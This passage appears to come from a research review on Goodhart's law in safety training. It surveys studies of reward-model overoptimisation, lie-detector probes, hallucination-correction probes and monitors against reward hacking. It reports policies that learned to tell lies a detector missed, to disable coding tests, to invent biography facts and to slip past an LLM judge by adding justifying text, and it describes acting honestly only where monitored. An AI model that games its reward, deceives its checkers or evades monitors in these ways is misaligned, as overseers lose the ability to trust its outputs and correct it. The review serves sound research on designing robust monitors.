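Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outputs into a region where the relationship seen in the original data no longer holds. In the data used to fit a probe, honest solutions might come with longer explanations, so the probe might give lower scores to longer explanations. This works fairly well for ordinary answers. But a policy trained to lower the score may write explanations longer than any in the data, where the extra length is unrelated to honesty. Gao and colleagues saw something similar with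 reward models: policies optimised against them wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp. Tests on typical outputs do not reveal the change in advance.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the causal link that made the proxy informative. For example, a plan to cheat may lead a model to mention cheating in its chain of thought, which a judge then flags. The judge can detect the plan this way because the plan causes the words. Training that acts directly on the words can remove them without changing the plan, and the judge's score then carries no information about the plan. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention because the training acts on a variable between the goal and the metric.

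Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals. A model whose goal was to keep cheating, and which could tell which situations the classifier covered, might behave honestly in those and cheat elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as a form of adversarial Goodhart. It is named after the (possibly untrue) story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their formal version of the effect, a regulator adds its metric to the agent's goal, and the agent pursues the metric in ways the regulator did not intend.

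*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The objection about breadth applies to some extent to safety classifiers. Using a classifier's score as a penalty makes it part of the policy's training objective, so every successful evasion would count as a cobra effect, whether the policy deliberately deceived the classifier or found a blind spot through random sampling. The two cases need different remedies. Fitting the classifier on more varied data may close a blind spot found by chance, but a policy that knows it is being examined can behave well on the new data too.

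### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far a policy can optimise against an imperfect score before real quality suffers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

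The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constant a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly errors reduce it. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to results they had already seen. The honest share in the three-behaviour table also rises and then falls as β decreases.

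"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since noise alone could not have caused it. The score fell more slowly with larger proxies and more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

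The KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also advise against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for similar changes in the two scores. A KL limit that proved safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

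Their formula also suggests that refitting the proxy on fresh data in k equal stages during training would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Refitting would reduce the damage from outputs unlike the earlier data, but not the loss from ordinary noise. They derived this result but did not test it. Each doubling of the number of stages would add the same fixed amount, so each extra stage would help less than the one before.

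DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers and never queries a reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint (β). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Models with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, whereas IPO with the largest model showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

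Part of the explanation is that the loss depends only on how the policy treats the answers in the dataset relative to one another, so it may not constrain how much probability goes to other answers. Rafailov and colleagues give a case with three possible answers, where one label ranks the first above the second and another label ranks the second above the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimises the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences missing from the data. If a safety classifier labels the pairs, outputs it never scored can likewise undo its effect. The training figures may not reveal the problem, since for DPO and SLiC, how accurately the model ranked the pairs had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

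Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train the proxy but found no clean scaling law. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. In its theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws exceeds the average by only about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations. No policy can use information that the comparisons do not contain, so once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

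The test of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, fitted on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the proposed curve and a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), but the proposed curve was significantly better for the larger proxies. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the data grow 500-fold but √(log M) grows by only about 40%, which is discouraging for a developer who hopes to train harder against a classifier by collecting more labels.

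They used best-of-n and an approximation to the exponential formula for π\*, which reweighted 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, and did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore show what happens near the ideal optimum for a pool of ordinary answers, and could not have revealed errors outside that pool. Their bound levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, so it can be used to estimate the available gain but not the loss from a careless run. Both studies measured general preference, and the constants could be quite different for a probe or a judge that looks for cheating.

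### Heavy-tailed errors

In the three-behaviour example, a large enough β kept undetected cheating rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with some kinds of error no KL penalty gives this protection. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x, as it does for power laws. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

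If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the starting model, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average reward by about 15 points at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it gains the same 15 points at a divergence of about 0.0003. A policy can therefore reach any average reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by producing larger errors more rarely. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, both policies would have a divergence of about 10.

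When the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model must have nearly the same average true value as that model. The reward can therefore be arbitrarily high with almost no improvement in true value, which is the outcome the paper's title refers to. In the earlier formula, Z is infinite at every β when the net reward is heavy-tailed, so the objective has no maximum.

The theory's reassuring result needs more assumptions. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues accept that the true value and the error are probably not independent in practice. They also show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, the error varies widely among mediocre outputs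 but disappears for very good and very bad ones, so strong selection on the proxy favours mediocre outputs.

Dependence is also their main explanation for the curves of Gao and colleagues. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the search's best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of more than 13. On this evidence, the decline in quality does not require heavy tails and may occur because high-error outputs tend to be bad. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and OpenAI's own reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

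The theorems also don't mean that training will find the catastrophic policies where they exist. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary training run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, so true value could still rise. They are more worried about developers who adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Training can then raise the reward within that limit by making the policy's rare hacks more extreme, and may reduce quality elsewhere to make room for them.

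*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the proxy as the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores, so selecting harder on the proxy lowers the goal's value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent.

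A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, and many safety classifiers provide one. If a flagged answer loses 3 points, a policy can gain at most 3 points by avoiding the flag. A penalty based on a probability is also bounded, because the probability lies between 0 and 1. A developer who penalises a probe's raw score w·h + b, before the function σ maps it into that range, loses this protection, because the policy can keep gaining reward by pushing the score further below zero. When the harm is heavy-tailed, however, a bounded penalty treats a disaster much like a minor fault. Bounding also doesn't prevent ordinary evasion. Every reward in the three-behaviour example lies between −1 and 2, and undetected cheating still reached 96%.

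## Training on the readings of a frozen model's internals

The previous section assumed that a classifier always gives the same text the same score, which is true of a judge that reads text but not of a probe that reads the policy's own activations. Each update changes those activations, so the probe can score the same text differently afterward. The policy can then lower its score either by writing something else or by representing the same text differently. Developers can rule out the second possibility by attaching the probe to a frozen copy, a fixed earlier version of the model. The policy writes an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. A change in the policy's own activations then affects the score only if it changes the text.

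Two studies trained policies using probe readings of a frozen model's internals. In one, many policies learned to tell lies that the probe missed. In the other, a policy learned to correct its own false claims, and the probes still seemed to work afterwards.

### What freezing changes

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the two routes as separate terms of a gradient. For a single answer x with score s(x), it simplifies to

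∇E[s(x)] = E[s(x)·∇log π(x)] + E[∇s(x)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's weights. The first term changes how likely the policy is to write each answer. The second changes the score of an answer while the answer stays the same. Developers who use the score only as a reward leave out the second term, but Fel and colleagues point out that this does not freeze the reader, since every update still shifts the activations that the probe reads. With a frozen copy, the second term is exactly zero, and a given text keeps the same score throughout training.

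A probe's scores can drift even when nobody trains against it. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), before reinforcement learning, researchers fitted a probe on a model's activations to tell whether a problem's answer could be derived from the information given. They then applied the probe unchanged to the trained model. In ten of the runs, it still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average underivable problem now scored between +2 and +13, so the probe's original threshold of zero would classify it as derivable.

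More reassuringly, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that the direction for each of three concepts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the same concept's direction after reinforcement learning, even in a model that had learned to hack its reward. The two findings are compatible, because a direction can stay the same while all the scores along it move up or down.

One drawback of freezing is that the copy has to process every answer, although a training run with a KL penalty already runs a reference model on the same text. Another is that the copy has access only to the text. It may detect that an answer contradicts the prompt, but not a plan or belief that exists only in the policy's activations. It also can't show what the policy based a decision on. In an example from Fel and colleagues, an outside judge can detect that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the screening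 model's score depends on it.

A probe on a frozen copy is therefore much like a reward model, and a policy can still exploit its errors by changing the text. In early experiments by Wong and colleagues, simple probes that read only the last token, or averaged over all tokens, became easy to evade as the policy's answers grew longer. Freezing the model that the probe reads would not prevent this.

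### A lie detector in the labelling

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, assumed that a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive labellers, who check the facts and prefer the truth. The developer pays for expensive labels on a few answers, fits a lie detector to them and runs it over the rest of the data. The expensive labellers then review the answers it flags.

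For this experiment, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each has a prompt containing several facts, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer reports the incident and the other denies it. Frontier models wrote the examples as instructed, so the researchers knew from the start which answer was false. They set aside 5% of the data for the detector and 5% for the final evaluation.

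The detector was a logistic regression on the last token's activations at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that was later trained. Its AUROC was 0.993. Depending on the threshold, it caught from about 35% to nearly 100% of lies.

An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. These rewards determined how often the simulated labellers preferred each answer in a pair. They chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The same reward formula implies that they would choose a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time, though the paper states 5%.

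If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average. Cundy and Gleave use this to explain why a developer might want such a detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and 300 known lies are enough to fit a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Finding those 300 lies and reviewing every flagged answer would take 18,000 expensive labels. If the developer used those labels for random checks instead, a lie would still earn about 1.5 points on average, more than the truth. With the detector, a lie would earn −0.4 points on average, provided the policy does not learn to evade the detector.

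They trained policies on the labelled pairs with both GRPO and DPO. For GRPO, they first fitted a reward model to the pairs and used it to score the policy's new answers. The detector never scored the policy's answers during training, so any evasion had to come from patterns in the labels that the reward model had picked up. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

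| Model | Lies the detector caught in the training data | KL strength (β) | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, no further training | – | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90% |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | all values tried | under 10% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. Below that threshold, which an appendix gives as nearer 60%, more than 85% of answers were deceptive, and the detector missed almost all of them. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed under 25% at realistic rates. That result is less impressive given that the original model already lied on 22% of the test questions, mostly where the prompt said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie or where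 the lie was harmless.

The GRPO policies did more than copy a general preference for lies in the data. By the formula above, lying earns more reward on average than honesty only when the detector catches less than a third of lies. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the average lie earned 0.29 points, less than honesty would have, so a policy that could not tell which lies would be caught should have been honest. The policy trained against this detector lied 93% of the time, so it must have learned which kinds of lie the detector missed.

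The evasion was limited in two ways. Most of the deceptive policy's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them while also raising more false alarms. The deception was also not always flat denial. Cundy and Gleave print three answers that a GRPO policy gave to one question, of which one was a direct lie, one was evasive and one admitted part of the truth.

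### Exploration, the KL penalty and the reward model

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO mainly to exploration. Under GRPO, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, so training could favour whatever made one lie score higher than another. DPO had only one pair of answers per question, which made it hard to tell whether a lie won because of its wording or because of the question. DPO could learn that labellers often preferred lies, but could not easily learn which lies the detector missed.

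This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. Only GRPO used a reward model, and the DPO runs included two refinements to the standard loss. In principle, a developer could lose DPO's advantage by repeating the process with the trained policy writing new pairs for the detector to label, because each round would bring the policy's own evasions back into the data.

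The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty's weight, β, increased. At β values below 0.05, however, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest setting, 0.001, the answers also collapsed into a single stock template. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, changing β made much less difference.

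The exponential formula from the previous section shows that something other than the KL penalty must have kept these last policies honest. An undetected lie earned one point more than the truth, which at the default β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of such a lie by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reward model had reproduced the intended rewards and training had reached its optimum, the policies would mostly have told undetected lies, unless such lies were extremely rare at the start. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

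They tested this with a second reward model, trained on the true reward for each answer instead of the labellers' choices. As expected, the detector then had to catch about 75% of lies, instead of 60%, to keep the policies honest. But they doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Given the exponential formula, though, a small change in reward can produce such a jump.

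The good results with strong detectors may therefore depend partly on a weak reward model. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so a larger reward model might find the detector's remaining blind spots. But detectors also improve with size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Policies of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though all were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

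A cheaper version of the method leaves out the reviewers and penalises every flagged answer, including truthful ones flagged by mistake. This would save 48,600 reviews in a typical case. In preliminary runs, it worked about as well as the full method at true positive rates up to 90%. Above that, deception began to rise again, and one policy trained with a detector at a 95% true positive rate lied much more. Cundy and Gleave think the extra false alarms at these higher rates may give the reward model more information about the detector.

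Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a training algorithm that explores little, such as DPO, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. The KL penalty and the monitor may be hard to maintain in practice. Frontier developers use ever lower KL penalties when they train reasoning models, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether penalties as strong as those in their experiments would be practical for that training.

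The experiments were also limited to one dataset, in which the detector's training examples came from the same distribution as the rest of the data, and they used a fixed formula in place of human labellers. The researchers expect the same factors to matter elsewhere but the exact thresholds to change. The data also included no measure of how useful an answer was, so the policies gave up only the extra point for an undetected lie when they were honest.

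### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reduce false factual claims, or hallucinations, by Gemma-3-12B-IT. A grader with web search can check claims reliably, but it is slow and expensive. They estimated that 300 training steps would cost at least $344,000 in searches if Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the rewards, compared with about $3,800 in computing for the probes. The $3,800 excludes the cost of fitting the probes, for which Gemini checked about 5 million claims and graded some 660,000 attempts to repair false ones.

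For example, the trained model stated in one answer that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the deal in 2019. To detect such errors, a localisation probe goes through the answer token by token and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends. A classification probe then reads the activations across the claim and estimates the probability that it is false, with a flagging threshold of 0.7.

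When a claim is flagged, the policy decides in a separate context whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage doing so. In this example, it retracted the claim, writing that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. One of two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, then estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error. This estimate is the main part of the reward during training.

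All four probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training. The frozen model also judged the text. Illegible passages lost 0.2 points, and passages that were too vague or did not match the chosen action received no reward. Otherwise, the reward was the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 for a correction and to at most 0.65 for a retraction. Because retractions are easier to learn, Prasad and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

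The policy trained for 360 steps with a KL penalty of 0.02. The current policy replaced the reference model every 192 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to the original Gemma for the whole run. The probes read the same frozen copy throughout.

### Where the 58% came from

The main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 test prompts. This figure measures the combined effect of the trained policy, the probes that flag its claims, the corrections inserted into its answers, and a selection step. In the selection step, the policy writes 32 versions of each correction, and the system takes a majority vote on what action to take, then uses the version that the reward probe scores highest.

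Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of the 58-point fall to the policy itself, which made fewer false claims even without corrections. The other 48 points come from run-time correction. Of these, 35 come from inserting corrections while the policy is still writing, which reduces false claims later in the answer. Perhaps the later text no longer builds on an earlier error, or the corrections make the model more cautious. The remaining 13 points come from the corrections and retractions that resolve individual claims.

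The full results let readers separate the effect of training from that of the run-time system. The table shows averages over three runs.

| System | False claims written per answer | Net number repaired | False claims left | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Original model with run-time correction | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | – | 15.8 | 10% |
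| Trained policy with run-time correction, one version of each | 9.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained policy with run-time correction, best of 32 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

More than half of the total reduction is possible without training. Goodfire's own web summary, *Features as Rewards*, likewise reports that inserting corrections from the untrained model reduces later false claims by 24.9%. Training added about 25 points to what the run-time system achieved by itself. Only 10 of those points would remain if a developer deployed the policy without the probes.

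Training with the reward improved the model on its own, which imitating good examples did not. When Prasad and colleagues instead fine-tuned the original model on the labelled corrections and retractions, the full system reduced hallucinations by 39%, but the model alone did not improve. They evaluated only one such run. The 10-point gain was also indirect, because the reward was given for the short corrections and not for the long answers. The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the gain did not come from saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time.

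Unfortunately, the training also made the model give up more true claims. When the classification probe flagged a true claim by mistake, the original model stood by it in about 37% of cases. The trained policy almost never did, because the reward gave no points for maintaining a flagged claim. Answers lost about one true claim each this way, which the 58% already takes into account. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction near the beginning also disrupted the rest. For example, the model denied knowing the legal case it was supposed to discuss, then kept retracting what it wrote about it.

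### Whether the probes still agreed with the grader

Overall, Gemini did not stop accepting the policy's corrections while the probe scores continued to rise, as would be expected if the policy had learned to fool the reward probes. Among false claims that the probes correctly flagged, Gemini judged that the original model corrected 4% and properly retracted 13%. By step 60, the policy had learned to retract about half of these claims but corrected hardly any. Training then mostly replaced retractions with corrections. After 360 steps, the policy corrected 17% and properly retracted 36%, about the same total as at step 60.

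This is good evidence that most of the learning was real. It is weaker evidence that no evasion occurred, because Gemini still rejected almost half of the trained policy's attempts, and the probes may have scored some of those highly. Gemini also supplied the labels used to fit the probes, so the policy could have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini and the probes shared. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project.

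Goodfire also tested whether the reward probes, fitted on the original model, would work on the trained policy's activations. It used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained policy's. Gemini accepted about 55% of the chosen attempts in both cases. Goodfire takes this as a sign that probes can remain useful as monitors after training.

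However, the test could not have shown much difference. A single attempt by the trained policy already succeeded 52% of the time, so choosing among 32 added only three points. With the original model, the same procedure had raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. The probes may have helped less because the policy had already learned most of what it could from them, or because its 32 attempts were too similar. When the choice among attempts makes little difference, two sets of activations will give similar results even if they often lead to different choices.

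The classification probe provides a clearer check because its score was never part of the reward. Reading each model's own activations, the probe caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained policy's. The 360 steps of reinforcement learning barely changed its detection rate, although nothing in the training pushed the policy to evade it.

Goodfire goes further and concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment does not test this, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model and changing the policy's own representations would not have increased its reward. Their stability therefore does not show that changing them would have been hard. The paper itself is more cautious and acknowledges that, with further optimisation, the policy might learn to evade the probes through its text.

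### Why the results differ

Only one of the two studies found widespread evasion. The difference more likely comes from their rewards than from freezing the reader, which both studies did. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, to imitate labellers who prefer a pleasing falsehood. In the hallucination study, a false correction that passed the probe earned no more than a true one that passed. Without the right answer, a policy could still earn up to 0.65 points by honestly retracting the claim. This fits Nanda's expectation that a model will tend to be honest when honesty is the easier way to earn the reward.

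The accuracy of the signal also mattered. In an earlier version of the hallucination project, Prasad and colleagues used written grades from Gemma itself instead of probes. The policy trained on those grades made more false claims than before, which they attribute to Gemma being poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. Cundy and Gleave also found that accuracy mattered when they weakened their detector.

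The two studies differ in how reliably failures could be identified. In DolusChat, the prompt contains the facts, so a grader can tell whether an answer is deceptive without outside knowledge. This makes the evasion hard to dispute, but it covers only lies that contradict the prompt. Prasad and colleagues studied claims about the real world, which are closer to what a deployed model gets wrong, but they had to rely on the same grader for training labels and evaluation. Their policy made mistakes rather than deceiving anyone for a reward, so the method's success there is little evidence of whether it would remove a behaviour that earns reward.

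Measuring the benefit of freezing alone would require two training runs that differ only in whether the probe reads a frozen copy or the policy being trained. Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers come closest. They used a frozen copy of the starting policy and scored each answer by where its activations fell on the line between the averages for harmful and harmless examples. Policies trained on this score gave less harmful answers than equally useful policies trained against probes that the developers kept updating, and monitors worked better on them afterwards. The two methods also used different types of probe, so some of the advantage may come from the frozen method's simpler probe.

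## Penalising or discarding flagged outputs during reinforcement learning

A developer who penalises or discards flagged outputs during training has to run the classifier on every new answer. A probe can use the policy's own activations, which avoids running a separate frozen copy of the model. However, training can then change those activations as well as the text.

Wong and colleagues carried out 670 training runs to find out when such interventions work. Besides the coding task, they built two others in which Qwen3-4B learned to exploit a flaw in the reward. In the medical task, the model answers a patient's question from an online forum. The patient also suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's reply and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The model learns to go along with patients' mistakes. In the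 biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns points for accuracy, quality and the number of factual claims. The number of claims counts double, and the model learns to invent facts.

The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. A single run can easily mislead. In their smaller study, *Steering RL Training* (2025), for example, most runs either avoided hacking altogether or ended with the model hacking on 40% to 60% of test problems.

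### Simple penalties against random errors

In the first experiments on the coding task, an answer lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it. The monitor was either a probe fitted on examples of lying and sycophancy from outside the task or the Qwen3 235B judge. With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained on the same problems without the loophole.

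For comparison, Wong and colleagues used their simulated monitors, with 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed the probe and the judge, both at preventing hacking and at preserving what the model learned about coding. The table gives the monitors' accuracy before training, which for the real monitors was measured on held-out solutions to coding problems. The last column is the third column minus the fourth.

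| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Probe, strict threshold | 67% | 13% | 1% | 12 points |
| Probe, standard threshold | 76% | 51% | 10% | 41 points |
| Probe, loose threshold | 70% | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 64 points |
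| GLM 5.1 judge | 85% | 67% | 4% | 63 points |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 92% | 87% | 5% | 82 points |

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to success. The Qwen judge was 16 points more accurate than the weaker of the two successful simulated monitors, yet it did no better.

### What a hack earns

An answer that disables the tests earns 3.5 points, 3 for passing and 0.5 for compiling. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and deducts 3 points each time, a hack earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average. By the time hacking typically starts, the model can honestly solve about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points before penalties. With false alarms on 10% of attempts, that falls to 1.25, still more than a hack earns. Wong and colleagues describe these false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but the 1.25 figure holds only if the monitor can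 wrongly flag any honest attempt, including failed ones, as random flipping does.

For a monitor with accuracy a, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 3a

trying: 1.55 − 3(1 − a)

Honest work has a higher average reward than hacking once the monitor's accuracy exceeds about 82.5%. At 70% accuracy, a hack receives an average of 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65, so the 70% monitor's results are better than these averages would predict.

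The same calculation works for a monitor with different error rates on hacks and honest answers. Suppose it flags a share t of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, the model solves a share p of the problems, and the penalty is w times the 3 points for a correct solution. Honest work then pays better when

w·(t − f) > 1 − p

With the standard penalty (w = 1) and a 35% solve rate, the difference between the two flagging rates must exceed 65 points for hacking to earn less expected reward than honest attempts. The probe does not reach this difference at any threshold, and the Qwen judge falls just short. Evasion is therefore not needed to explain some of the failures, because hacking still earned more expected reward even with the penalty.

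GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so p should be the solve rate for each problem. On a problem the model cannot solve, p is zero, and no monitor can satisfy the inequality with the standard penalty, because a caught hack earns 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, and a missed one earns 3.5. *Steering RL Training* includes a run that failed for this reason, and recommends a penalty large enough to bring the average hack below the 0.5 points that most wrong answers receive.

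### Why random errors do less harm

The difference t − f also appears in research on reinforcement learning with faulty answer checkers, where it is called Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checkers. Random errors shrink the learning signal to a size proportional to this index. They may also raise every answer's reward by the same amount, but GRPO removes this increase when it subtracts the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training still works as long as the index is above zero, and that below zero, more compute is wasted or makes the policy worse. In those studies the checker supplies the whole reward. A safety classifier has a harder task because its signal has to outweigh a reward that already favours the hack.

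Some models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on sums with several decimal numbers and added flaws to a correct checker. Random errors only slowed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers written in a certain format also only slowed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

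Wrongly accepting answers, which corresponds to missing a hack, did lasting damage. In one set of runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. The share of correct answers levelled off at 64% with one keyword and ended below 1% with another, compared with 86% under a correct checker. The second keyword led the model to write program code and make up the result, whereas the model inserted the first into otherwise normal working.

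The damage depended on how often the model used the keyword at the start and how much extra reward the keyword earned. A keyword that the checker accepted only half the time did not become more common. The checker's total number of errors predicted the damage less well. A checker that accepted near misses on one side of the right answer could cause collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made strictly more errors.

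This helps to explain the result for the simulated monitors. The probe at its standard threshold and the 70% simulated monitor had almost the same difference between flagging rates, at 41 and 40 points respectively. But some versions of a hack escaped the probe more often than others, and training could favour those. Every version had the same 30% chance of escaping the simulated monitor, so the policy gained nothing by rewriting a hack.

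### How policies got past the monitors

Hacks that the Qwen judge missed were more likely to include text explaining or justifying them. Explanations followed the code in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge. The judge's instructions said not to trust such explanations, but this evidently was not enough. Each trait on its own correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so these traits explain only part of its failure. Judges not used in training also became less accurate.

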